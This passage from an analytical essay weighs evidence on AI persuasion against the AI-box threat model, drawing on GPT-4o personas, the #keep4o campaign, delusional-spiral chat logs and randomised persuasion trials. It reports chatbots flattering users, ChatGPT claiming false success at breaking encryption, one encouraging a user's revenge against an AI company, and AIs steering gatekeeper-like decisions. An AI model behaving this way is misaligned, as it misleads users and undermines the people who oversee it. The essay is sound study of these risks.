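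Private conversations would be stronger evidence, but Lopez found few of them. The user had often begun these by pasting in a seed prompt, so the "awakening" looks more like something the user requested than something the chatbot initiated. However, she says that GPT-4o, unlike almost any other model, also produced such personas without being asked.

The cause of the sudden growth is uncertain too. Lopez found almost nothing before January 2025 and a burst of cases at the start of April. He blames an update of 27 March, because the GPT-4o update that many people blame came out in late April, too late to explain the burst. OpenAI withdrew that later update because it flattered users so heavily. ChatGPT also gained its memory of past chats on 10 April, the change that seems to have convinced James. The three changes came within about a month, so their effects are hard to tell apart by date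 alone.

### Whether "parasite" is the right word

Lopez uses the word "parasitic" for cases in which the persona harms the user. She points out that a biological parasite needs no intentions, and she thinks the personas most likely developed a way of spreading by accident. She believes most of the relationships are harmful because the persona reinforces the user's false beliefs, but the outcomes she saw ranged from a saved life to a death.

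A reader objected that she had said much more about the texts than about what the users believed. If users think they are helping sentient beings in serious trouble, the reader argued, then posting odd messages on Reddit is natural, and "misguided altruism" describes it better than parasitism, which hosts don't normally choose. The reader compared her survey to an account of Christianity that describes how converts change and what they build but never mentions what Christians believe. Another reader preferred her focus on the texts, arguing that personas that demand rights will spread better than personas that don't, whether or not any of them is sentient. The first reader replied that this still doesn't explain why people choose to pass the message on.

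Lopez replied that a persona could be a parasite even if its user had good motives. An ant whose behaviour is controlled by the cordyceps fungus might feel happy and want to share the feeling, she said, but the fungus would still be a parasite. She also thought that altruism was only part of the users' motive, because the personas had given them an inflated sense of their own importance.

On the available evidence, the reader seems to be right. "Parasite" suggests that the persona took the initiative, and we can't tell that from the public posts. The altruistic reading is no more comforting to anyone designing a box. If a guard comes to believe that the prisoner is a person who suffers, opening the door starts to look like the decent thing to do. Charlotte's question about imprisonment appealed to the engineer's conscience in this way.

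Lopez has tried to protect the personas herself, although she thinks the personas may be making a first, clumsy attempt at a takeover and advises developers to keep the personas' writings out of training data. She has begun to archive spores in encrypted form, has invited readers to send in their own, and would like to run some of the personas in a community if she can get funding. Her reasons include an estimate of the chats' combined moral weight. She assumed 190 million daily ChatGPT users, one new chat each per day, and 65 per cent of chats on GPT-4o, which gives about 15.8 billion separate chats over the 128 days from the start of April to the model's withdrawal. If each deserved even 0.01 per cent of the moral weight of a person, she reasoned, together they would matter as much as 1.58 million people.

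The multiplication is correct, but the result depends almost entirely on the 0.01 per cent figure, which is a guess, and on counting every chat as a separate candidate for personhood. Arguments of this form will nearly always favour the prisoner, because a small chance of a very large wrong is hard to dismiss. A guard could read one in an essay without ever talking to the AI.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

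GPT-4o, the model involved in most of Lopez's cases, also inspired the largest campaign on behalf of a chatbot so far. OpenAI released it in May 2024, and it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. On 7 August 2025 the company made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users. At GPT-5's launch event, presenters had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought the model back as an option.

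The reprieve lasted about six months. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, and this time it did not reverse its decision. The company's reasons were that the newer models now had more of the warmth people had missed and that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. That would be roughly 190,000 people, based on the 190 million daily users that Lopez had assumed.

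Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 original posts with the hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026. The posts were in 38 languages and came from 6,270 accounts, about ten per account. Posting peaked sharply during the first protest in August, but was highest around the final retirement in February. The campaign therefore failed in February despite being larger than when it succeeded in August. By then, fewer customers were still using the model and OpenAI had something closer to a replacement to offer them. These changes probably affected the outcome more than the number of posts did.

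### What the defenders said they were defending

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examines the first protest through 1,482 English-language posts from 6 to 14 August 2025. Two researchers read all of the posts and sorted them by what the writers said they had lost. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, about 13 per cent described depending on it for work, and about 6 per cent did both. Most posts fit none of the study's categories. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so a few frequent posters could have a large effect on these figures.

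Some users were attached to a named character. One wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Lopez's dyads believed that a persona could move to another model if someone described it well enough, but this user believed that Rui could exist only on 4o, so the only option was to persuade the company to keep it. Lai thinks this helps explain why the posts contain so many demands on OpenAI and so few plans to go elsewhere. Wu found much the same over the longer period, with only 2.3 per cent of posts mainly about alternatives.

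Lai also tested whether the way OpenAI removed the model had contributed to the protest. Among posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 27.7 per cent also mentioned rights, consent or fair treatment, compared with 14.9 per cent of the rest. In the 31 posts with the strongest language, such as "forced" or "imposed", the figure was 51.6 per cent. Posts about lost choice were not significantly more likely to express grief or friendship. The comparison can't establish cause, and 31 posts are very few, but it suggests that much of the anger was about how OpenAI had treated its customers.

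Wu looked at the reasons people gave for keeping GPT-4o. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason, 37 per cent cited trust or a continuing relationship, 31 per cent the model's style or the quality of its replies, 29 per cent users' rights, and 28 per cent the lack of an equal replacement. A post could fall under two headings, and most did. A language model, GPT-4o mini, sorted the posts, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the general impression that no single reason dominated.

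### Whether GPT-4o recruited its defenders

Some observers think the model had, in effect, talked people into protecting it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned for emotional attunement can influence its users until they actively oppose its retirement. Lopez at first thought GPT-4o had found such a successful tactic by luck, but later she was less sure. She added that future models will know the tactic works.

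The simpler explanation is that customers liked a product and complained when the company took it away. OpenAI similarly said that paying subscribers had told it they needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming, and that they preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. Users of Facebook and Reddit have also organised against changes to those services, as Lai notes, without any chatbot to persuade them. The many posts about rights and missing replacements fit this explanation. The grief fits less well, although users of Replika, a companion app, were distraught in 2023 when the company scaled back its romantic features.

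Both explanations predict that people will write lovingly about GPT-4o in public, so neither Lai's posts nor Wu's can show which is right. The evidence for that would be in the private chats. If GPT-4o often brought up its own retirement and urged users to campaign, that would be persuasion in the sense that matters for the AI-box argument. It seems unlikely that it did so often without a prompt. A model's training ends long before its developer announces a retirement date, so GPT-4o would have had to learn of the plan from the user or a web search. GPT-4o may still have written some of the campaign's posts, since Lopez found many accounts in which a persona wrote nearly everything. Neither Lai nor Wu measured how many of the posts it wrote.

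Present evidence favours the product explanation, though that explanation overlaps with persuasion. Developers train chatbots partly on human approval, which favours whatever people like. If this training makes a model warm and attentive, some users will defend it when the company tries to withdraw it, even if the model never planned to win them over. Burtell and Woodside's broad definition of persuasion would probably cover that.

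OpenAI does resemble a gatekeeper in that it had full authority over the model and reversed a decision about it within days. No other chatbot in these cases came so close to changing its keeper's mind. But the pressure was commercial, coming from paying subscribers, and would not have counted under Yudkowsky's rules. The campaigners also wanted something milder than release. They asked for GPT-4o to stay on OpenAI's servers, under OpenAI's control. Some people at the company had no sympathy for the request. In November 2025, Wu reports, a member of OpenAI's technical staff publicly called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and added, "I hope it dies soon."

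## What chat logs and usage figures show about persuasion

Some ChatGPT users have given journalists and researchers their full chat histories. These logs are the best available evidence on who persuaded whom, because they record both sides of the conversation. Public posts about GPT-4o could not show whether the model had persuaded users to defend it, because its messages to them were private. Most of the logs come from people who say a chatbot harmed them, so they can show how such persuasion happens but can't be used to estimate how common it is.

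### Allan Brooks and "Lawrence"

Allan Brooks, the Toronto recruiter whose story ended James's rescue attempt, gave his entire ChatGPT history to The New York Times. The newspaper's analysis, which DT Next reprinted as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, covers 300 hours of conversation over 21 days in May 2025. Brooks wrote about 90,000 words and ChatGPT wrote more than a million.

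The conversation began after Brooks's eight-year-old son asked him to watch a video about pi, and Brooks asked ChatGPT to explain the number. They moved on to physics, and Brooks remarked that current ways of modelling the world seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional universe. ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript, thought this was the point where ChatGPT's replies changed from fairly accurate to flattering. Eight hours after the question about pi, Brooks asked whether he sounded delusional, since he had not even finished high school. ChatGPT answered that he was "not even remotely crazy" and listed people without degrees who had changed the world, including Leonardo da Vinci.

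The chatbot, which Brooks named Lawrence, told him that their new mathematics could break the encryption that protects payments. At first it wrote real programs to test this, and when they made little headway, it reported success anyway and told him to warn people. Brooks wrote to security professionals and the US National Security Agency, using messages that Lawrence had drafted, and telephoned the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. When almost nobody replied, Lawrence said this was because the findings were too serious. Michigan Public reported that Brooks also came to believe the mathematics had made ChatGPT sentient and let it operate outside its rules.

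Brooks had doubts throughout and asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, but it reassured him each time. He stopped believing the story only after he consulted a second chatbot, Google's Gemini, which called the chance that it was true "extremely low (approaching 0%)". He took this answer back to ChatGPT, which conceded after a long argument.

A guard who checks his judgement only with the prisoner would have the same problem. Talking to friends did not solve it for Brooks. When he told his best friend, Louis, about the discoveries, Louis replied "You might be onto something!" and came to believe in them too. James's case suggests that guards should talk to colleagues, but colleagues who hear only the guard's version may come to share his belief.

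Gemini helped because it hadn't been part of the earlier conversation, and probably not because it had better judgement. When the Times gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 excerpts of up to 20 messages from the middle of the conversation and asked for the next reply, both confirmed the breakthroughs much as ChatGPT had.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, also analysed the transcript, using software that labels messages automatically. According to Futurism, more than 85 per cent of the ChatGPT messages he checked showed unwavering agreement, and more than 90 per cent affirmed that Brooks was unique. Nolan (2025) reported in Fortune that OpenAI already had tools that could have detected this.

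### Persuasion without a plan

The AI in the 2002 dialogue already has the goal of escaping when the conversation starts, and it chooses its words to that end. How developers build and train chatbots is enough to explain most of what happened to Brooks, without assuming that the chatbot had a similar goal.

Developers train chatbots partly on human approval. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) describes a common method in which people judge a model's replies, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and the developer adjusts the chatbot to write replies that the second model scores highly. If people like agreement and praise even slightly more than correction, the chatbot learns to agree and praise, so sycophancy can appear without anyone intending it. Developers now use other training material too, but human approval remains central.

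The LessWrong post *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT* adds that language models are extremely good at inferring things about a writer from small clues. A chatbot can therefore learn to give each user what they would like, which may be a recipe for chilli or the persona of a newly awakened machine. The post quotes someone who had a psychotic episode after working on the assumption that a chatbot was conscious. "I was asking leading questions", the person wrote, and the chatbot gave leading answers.

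Sycophancy explains why ChatGPT praised Brooks's ideas, but not why it started warning him about surveillance by a national security agency. A language model also continues whatever text it is given, which helps explain the warnings. Toner calls chatbots "improv machines". She said that once the story was about an earth-shattering discovery, telling him to get some sleep would have been a lame next line. Jared Moore, a computer scientist at Stanford who also read the transcript, suggested that the model had learned its cliffhangers from thrillers and film scripts. Brooks had started the story with a remark about physics, apparently without realizing it.

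A story developed in one chat used to end when the user started another, because the model retained nothing from the first. ChatGPT's memory now brings details from earlier chats into new ones, so a role can continue for weeks.

Gold also reported that OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards work well in short conversations but may become unreliable in long ones. This is probably because a long conversation contains more text in which the chatbot has already gone along with the user, which weakens the effect of its safety training. Microsoft avoided this problem in Bing by limiting conversations to five turns.

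ChatGPT gained nothing from Brooks's delusion. It urged him to contact experts, which a deceiver with something to protect would avoid, and it eventually told him that the story was false. *AI-Induced Psychosis*, on the website for a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, nevertheless takes a darker view. Because ChatGPT can explain why encouraging a delusion is wrong and still encourage one, it argues that such models "steer toward other, weirder outcomes that nobody asked for".

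The transcript gives this view some support, because ChatGPT kept giving Brooks new reasons to continue. But it could have done that without planning ahead. It would be more worrying if a chatbot gave up a user's approval now to get something from him later, and nothing the Times reported looks like that.

### How much each side contributed

Moore later led the first detailed study of such logs, *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026). The study covered 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm, many of them members of the support group that Brooks helped found. Where the logs recorded the model, it was usually GPT-4o. The researchers drew up 28 categories of behaviour and had another language model label every message.

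More than 70 per cent of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic in some way, and 37.5 per cent attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas. In 21.2 per cent, the chatbot claimed or implied that it had feelings or consciousness. That category is broad enough to include "I believe in you, with every ounce of my soul". Among the users' messages, 15.5 per cent showed delusional thinking.

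These percentages are rough and probably too high. When the researchers checked a random sample of 280 messages by hand, they agreed with only 19 of the model's 49 positive labels.

The chatbots tended to follow the users' lead. A chatbot was 2.3 times as likely to claim or imply sentience within three messages of a user treating it as a person, and 3.9 times as likely after a user expressed romantic interest. Messages expressing romantic interest, from either side, also predicted that the rest of the conversation would be more than twice as long. Romance may keep people talking, or people who were going to talk for hours anyway may be more likely to bring it up.

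Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, tried to measure how much users and chatbots influenced each other. They used 390,447 messages from the chat logs of 19 people, apparently much the same logs. An experiment would have meant trying to make people delusional, so they instead tested statistically whether one side's delusional messages helped predict the other side's, beyond what the other side's own earlier messages predicted.

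In their model, each delusional message adds to a running total of influence, which shrinks by a fixed proportion with every turn. For the user's next message, the calculation is:

log-odds of delusion = baseline + (*b*₁ × remaining influence of the chatbot's messages) + (*b*₂ × remaining influence of the user's own messages)

The odds are the chance that the message endorses a delusion divided by the chance that it does not, and the log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio. The numbers *b*₁ and *b*₂ set the strength of each influence. The chatbot's messages have a matching formula. The half-life in the table is the number of turns a message takes to lose half its influence.

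| Influence | Strength | Half-life in turns | Average accumulated effect (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

A delusional message from the user has a strong effect on the chatbot's reply, but that effect is almost gone after two turns. The chatbot's effect on the user starts out weaker and lasts longer. The largest average effect, 1.09, is the chatbot's on itself, and it roughly triples the odds that the chatbot's next message will endorse a delusion. The statistical model fitted the data significantly worse when the researchers removed the chatbot's influence on the user.

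So the users seem to have introduced the sudden turns, and the chatbots kept the story going. This fits Brooks's transcript well but is quite different from the 2002 dialogue, in which the AI leads and the guard resists. But the method can't prove that either side influenced the other. If a user's mood keeps a conversation on a delusional subject for an hour, each side's messages will help to predict the other's even if neither changed what the other would have written. The labels also record what people typed, which may not be what they believed.

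### Who first raised sentience or escape

No one seems to have published a count of how often the chatbot raised sentience or escape before the user did, or the reverse. This is odd, because the researchers already have the messages in order and would only need to find the first one on each subject.

The short case descriptions that Moore and colleagues give for all 19 people partly answer this. AI sentience is a theme in nine. In three, the user did something that invited it. One supplied the chatbot with a large amount of text about AI consciousness, another asked it to play a prophet, and a third asked for a ritual message that would preserve its personality. In the other six, it is unclear who started it. None of the nine descriptions mentions the chatbot raising its own sentience without encouragement, though a short summary could easily leave that out. Lopez, however, reported in her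 survey of spiral personas that GPT-4o sometimes produced them unasked.

None of the descriptions includes a plan to move a chatbot off its developer's computers. The closest any user came was to write of no longer paying "the corporation that keeps you enslaved in here". Many of these people feared that the company would erase their chatbot, and some used rituals and coded messages to preserve its memory. One user believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend and threatened to kill people there. The chatbot suggested that he try to resurrect her first, and wrote that if he still wanted revenge afterwards, he should take it with her beside him.

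That reply is the study's most alarming example of a chatbot encouraging someone to act against its makers. The user came up with the threat himself, and the chatbot built it into the story instead of trying to stop him. A company's staff would be in danger whether or not the chatbot intended anything by its reply.

### Replayed conversations and simulated users

Newer models do better when researchers put them into the same conversations. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used 589 excerpts from the chat histories of 18 people who had experienced delusions. At each user message, the model under test read the real conversation up to that point and wrote one reply, which another model scored for 16 kinds of behaviour.

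The original chatbots' replies had shown delusional behaviour 86.2 per cent of the time. When GPT-4o, which had written most of those replies, was tested again, its figure was 50.3 per cent. Some improvement was likely even with no change of model, because the researchers had chosen the excerpts for their bad replies. The figure for GPT-5.4, the latest OpenAI model in the test, was 15.6 per cent, which is still a large drop when fairly compared with GPT-4o's second result. Progress was uneven across companies, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 64.1 per cent, and every model showed at least some of the behaviours.

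The same test gives the best evidence that long conversations weaken safeguards, because the researchers controlled the length. When they added 350 more earlier messages before an excerpt, models failed to discourage self-harm in suicidal users 41.1 per cent of the time, up from 30.0 per cent.

Other researchers have used simulated users, partly because real logs are hard to get. MIT Media Lab's *The Chatbot Delusion Crisis* describes simulations in which chatbots played people in distress, based on 18 publicly reported cases. Researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London tested five models with a fictional delusional user. Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro encouraged the delusions, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 did much better, 404 Media reported.

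Simulated users are a good way to compare models, but they can't show whether a model persuades anyone. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) instructs one simulated user to believe that the chatbot is conscious or becoming so, to grow more convinced when it gives confident or validating answers, and then to begin acting on the belief. This user is therefore the first to raise sentience in every conversation, and validation strengthens its belief because the instructions require it.

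### How common it is among ordinary users

People who join a support group are not typical users. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom worked at Anthropic, examined 1.5 million ordinary conversations that people had with the company's chatbot Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. A language model sorted the conversations so that no person had to read them. It classified about one in 1,300 (0.076 per cent) as having a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality, for example because Claude had confirmed a delusion.

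The study found signs of actual distortion, such as a user acting on a false belief, in 0.048 per cent of conversations, or about 720. One group of about 50 included beliefs about AI consciousness and corporate abuse, and conspiracy theories about the police and aliens. Some of these users cancelled subscriptions, ended relationships or prepared public announcements. The study does not report how many acted for the AI's sake. The true rate of distortion could be higher, because people don't always return to a chat to report what they did.

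The user, rather than Claude, usually proposed the false belief and asked for confirmation. Claude gave it, and the user built on the answer. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of this kind got more approval than average. A developer who trains on user approval would therefore reward replies that mislead people.

The best-known figure is OpenAI's October 2025 estimate that around 0.07 per cent of weekly users, and 0.01 per cent of messages, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania (Raicu, *About Chatbot Psychosis*). ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.07 per cent was about 560,000 people.

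The figure doesn't show that ChatGPT made any of them ill. Psychosis and mania existed long before chatbots, and people who have them use ChatGPT too. Columbia Magazine reports that more than a million people worldwide develop schizophrenia or a related disorder each year, and it quotes researchers who see no reason to think that chatbot use alone can cause psychosis. To show that ChatGPT caused illness, OpenAI would have to compare similar people who did and did not use it, or follow users from before they started. Georgetown Law pointed out that OpenAI also did not describe its method in detail and that it warned later figures might not be comparable.

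The figure also doesn't measure how many people did something for a chatbot. A user who writes that his neighbours are spying on him may be psychotic without having any views about AI. Lemoine, or the engineer who fell for Charlotte, might have shown no signs of psychosis. Even experts who study a whole case can disagree about whether someone was psychotic. A psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of Brooks's transcript saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features, but Brooks's therapist did not think he had been psychotic.

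### Eight hundred cases and one guard

When chatbots have very many users, many striking cases of persuasion can occur even if the chance of persuading any one user is tiny. Suppose each person independently has a probability *p* of coming to believe that a chatbot needs their help and acting on that belief. Among *N* people, the expected number of cases is *Np*, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

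Nobody has measured *p*, but if it were one in a million per user, the expected number of cases among 800 million users would be 800, and at least one case would be almost certain. A service with about 693,000 users would have an even chance of at least one case.

A single guard with the same *p* would have a one-in-a-million chance of giving in. A real guard might talk to the AI every working day, which Datawitch thought would favour the AI. But if the guard had a separate one-in-a-million chance of giving in each day, the total risk after 2,500 working days, or about ten years, would still be only a quarter of 1 per cent.

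Cases like James's are therefore to be expected even if chatbots almost never persuade anyone to help them. They show that *p* is above zero, meaning that text can persuade at least some people to do so. Yudkowsky claimed that a transhuman AI could probably persuade a particular guard who had resolved to refuse. For that guard, *p* would have to be above one half, at least 500,000 times the value in the example.

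The example ignores two things that matter. First, some people are easier to persuade than others, and a developer would presumably choose guards who are harder to persuade than the average customer. Second, users of one chatbot are not independent, because they all talk to the same model. An update that makes it more flattering raises *p* for everyone at once, so cases will come in bursts, as they seem to have done in the spring of 2025. The expected number of cases is still correct if *p* is the average across all users, but the formula for the probability of at least one case is no longer exact when users are not independent. Guards who all talk to the same AI would not be independent either, so adding more of them would protect a box less than the formula suggests.

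Like James, the 800 people in the example have no way to release an AI. For an actual escape, *N* is the number of people who could copy the weights or open the connection. If a company had 1,000 such employees, each with the same one-in-a-million chance of being persuaded, the risk that at least one would be persuaded is about one in a thousand. A more persuasive AI would increase that risk by raising *p*, and the company could reduce it by giving fewer people access or requiring two people to agree.

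## Controlled experiments on how far AI can persuade people

A randomised experiment can estimate what users would have believed without the chatbot, which chat logs can't show. Researchers randomly assign people either to a persuasive conversation or to a control group, which usually chats about something harmless, and then compare the two groups. In the largest recent series of experiments, AI was more persuasive than every group of human persuaders the researchers could recruit, but the people it persuaded were not guarding anything, unlike the gatekeeper in the AI-box experiment.

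### AI against debate champions and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, run from October 2025 to May 2026, with 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. The team preregistered all four experiments, publishing their plans before collecting data so that they could not pick a favourable analysis afterwards.

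Three of the experiments measured opinions. Each participant rated a British policy position from 0 to 100, talked by text to a persuader who argued for it, and then rated it again. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, and the researchers did not tell participants whether the persuader was a person or an AI. The control group chatted with ChatGPT about a neutral subject.

The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of whom were world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000, with a bonus for each conversation based on how they compared with the AI. The 19 canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. Another 87 persuaders were the best performers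 in a four-round tournament that began with 1,154 people.

| Persuader | Number | Preparation | Shift in opinion compared with control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 6 models | Instructions to persuade with information | About 13 points |
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | None | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 points |
| Best tournament players | 87 | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 points |
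| Elite debaters | 56 | Choice of issues, research and practice | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | A further 8 hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 points |

The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made about 50% more factual claims but were only 1 point more persuasive, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers also estimated a persuasiveness score for each human persuader in the first two experiments, and the best scored 4 points below the AI.

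An average shift in opinion doesn't show how many people changed sides. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to the different human groups. This is the most worrying result for anyone who plans to rely on a gatekeeper. However, a mild opponent presumably needed to move only a few points to count as a supporter.

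### Why the AI won

The AI wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. To test whether these differences affected persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues restricted some of the AI persuaders to the debaters' pace and approximate message length. The restricted AI was as persuasive as the coached debaters, to one decimal place.

The researchers think the extra words persuaded people because they contained more facts, or what looked like facts. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75 per cent. Participants were also very poor at noticing falsehoods. Whether they felt lied to had almost no connection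 with the share of a persuader's claims that were wrong.

These are correlations among a small number of groups, and they don't show why claims persuade. A long list of claims may be more likely to include the one a particular reader cares about, or may just make the case look strong. The researchers also suggest that long, rapid messages leave less time to think of objections. Tuxedage had relied on this effect against SoundLogic.

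*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) reported an earlier experiment that set Claude 3.5 Sonnet against paid human persuaders in a live quiz. It linked the model's advantage partly to a feature of its style, the use of words that express complete certainty. But Hackenburg and colleagues found that their AI persuaders used fewer such words than the humans did. The explanation that AI persuades through information has more support, because chatbots in the 2025 election trials also became less persuasive when they could not offer evidence, according to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*.

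The speed result suggests an easy precaution, which is to limit how much a boxed AI writes and how quickly. Operators could do this without understanding the AI's intentions. The limits would bring today's models down to about the level of a champion debater. They would not make a gatekeeper safe from persuasion, since Yudkowsky and Tuxedage both won runs of the experiment at human typing speed.

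### Whether more capable models persuade better

The AI-box argument assumes that an AI becomes more persuasive as it becomes more intelligent. The trials give this some support, but less than the rapid progress of the models might suggest.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) tested 19 models in conversations with 76,977 people. Talking to GPT-4o shifted opinion by 2.94 points more than reading a fixed message from it, an increase of 41 per cent. For the newer and larger GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.60 points, or 52 per cent. The total shift from a conversation works out to about 10.1 points for GPT-4o and 10.5 for GPT-4.5, so the stronger model had very little advantage.

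*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven leading models in two survey experiments with 19,145 people. The models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, with Anthropic's Claude models the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least. This ranking does not show whether intelligence explains the differences, because developers also train their models to write in different ways and to refuse different requests.

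The trend is clearer over a longer period. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of seven studies, all from 2025 or earlier, that found no significant difference between AI and human persuaders. In the 2026 trials, AI was clearly more persuasive than experts. Some of this improvement may come from better instructions and live conversation, which the older studies did not always use.

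If the volume of claims explains most of the lead, the lead may stop growing. A model that already replies in under a second can't gain much from being faster, and a guard can read only a limited number of claims in an hour. A transhuman AI would then have to rely on something else, such as choosing better arguments, which these trials have barely tested.

### How long the effect lasts

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues went back to their participants for a follow-up they had not preregistered. Among the 2,782 people who rated the policies again, typically ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* had found that 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month.

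Later information can also undo AI persuasion. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk to AI models about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. Models instructed to argue for the theory raised belief in it substantially, but a later correction reversed the increase.

If the effect of persuasion fades, that protects voters better than it protects the box, because a guard needs to open the box only once. A compulsory delay between the guard's decision and the AI's release would help if most of the fading happens in the first day or two. SoundLogic's change of mind suggests that it sometimes does, but the follow-ups came much too late to measure fading that early.

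### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a slower method of persuasion. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that argued against their existing view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally, without revealing that it was doing so. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third also used an unmodified chatbot, but then had one openly persuasive conversation.

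Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's opinions vary), while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points.

The most likely reason is that people seldom discuss economic policy with a chatbot, so the covert one had few chances to persuade them. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably exaggerate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone to sit through an argument. Their conclusion does not extend to the AI-box experiment, whose rules require the gatekeeper to stay in the conversation for two hours. A real gatekeeper would presumably have to read the AI's messages as part of the job. The conditions that produced the 21-point result are therefore closer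 to the gatekeeper's situation than those that produced the 1-point result.

The covert method resembles what a patient AI might do over months of routine work with the people guarding it. The small effect is mildly reassuring, although an AI would have more chances to influence them if its work often gave it reason to discuss its own confinement.

### From opinions to actions

Opening the box is an action, and people often don't act on their opinions. In the fourth experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers from the same fundraising firm, which had raised more than £800,000 for the charity in earlier years. The AI explained in concrete terms what a donation would achieve.

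Compared with a neutral conversation, talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence, more than three times the 6.6 pence increase from talking to a canvasser. Most of the AI's advantage came from persuading donors to give more. The share of people who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers. About four and a half months later, when participants received another £1, neither conversation had a detectable effect on what they gave.

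Donating is the outcome in these four experiments most like releasing an AI, because the participant gives up something real, but the two are still very different. Linch objects that decisions about pennies may not carry over to larger gifts. Participants also had no particular reason to refuse a children's charity, and someone with doubts could compromise by giving 30p. A gatekeeper must either release the AI or refuse, so the share of participants who gave anything is a better comparison than the amount given, and the AI's lead on that measure was modest.

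*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports a separate pair of experiments that measured a yes-or-no action, signing a petition. The experiments collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 British adults. A model tried to persuade participants to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Participants counted as having signed only if they went to another website and entered a name and email address. Conversations of about seven minutes increased signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

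The versions of the AI that changed opinions most differed from those that got the most signatures. Giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change their minds, but it was the least effective of eight strategies for getting them to sign. The AI changed opinions mainly among people who did not already support the cause and increased signing mainly among people who did.

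This fits the cases of Lemoine and James, who were already sympathetic when they began to act for a chatbot. An AI facing a hostile guard would have to change his opinion and then get him to act on it, and different methods seem to work best for each. Two hours may be enough for both, but seven-minute conversations can't show that.

The experiment closest to a gatekeeper's decision is *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026), in which 120 people made four decisions with the help of an AI. The AI had a hidden goal in two of the four. One decision was about how much access to give an AI, specifically whether to let a coding assistant read and change everything in the user's home directory. Across all the scenarios, when the AI had a hidden goal, people's decisions matched that goal 65.4 per cent of the time.

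That figure overstates how persuasive the AI was. One of the other decisions was a choice between two job candidates, and participants choosing at random would have picked the AI's candidate half the time. They also had good reason to expect honest help, and nobody had asked them to deny the AI access to anything. *AI Chatbots Are Better at Scamming People Than Human Scammers, Study Finds* (Prada, 2026) describes a simulated investment scam with a similar outcome, in which people trusted a chatbot more than a human scammer and were more likely to do what it asked.

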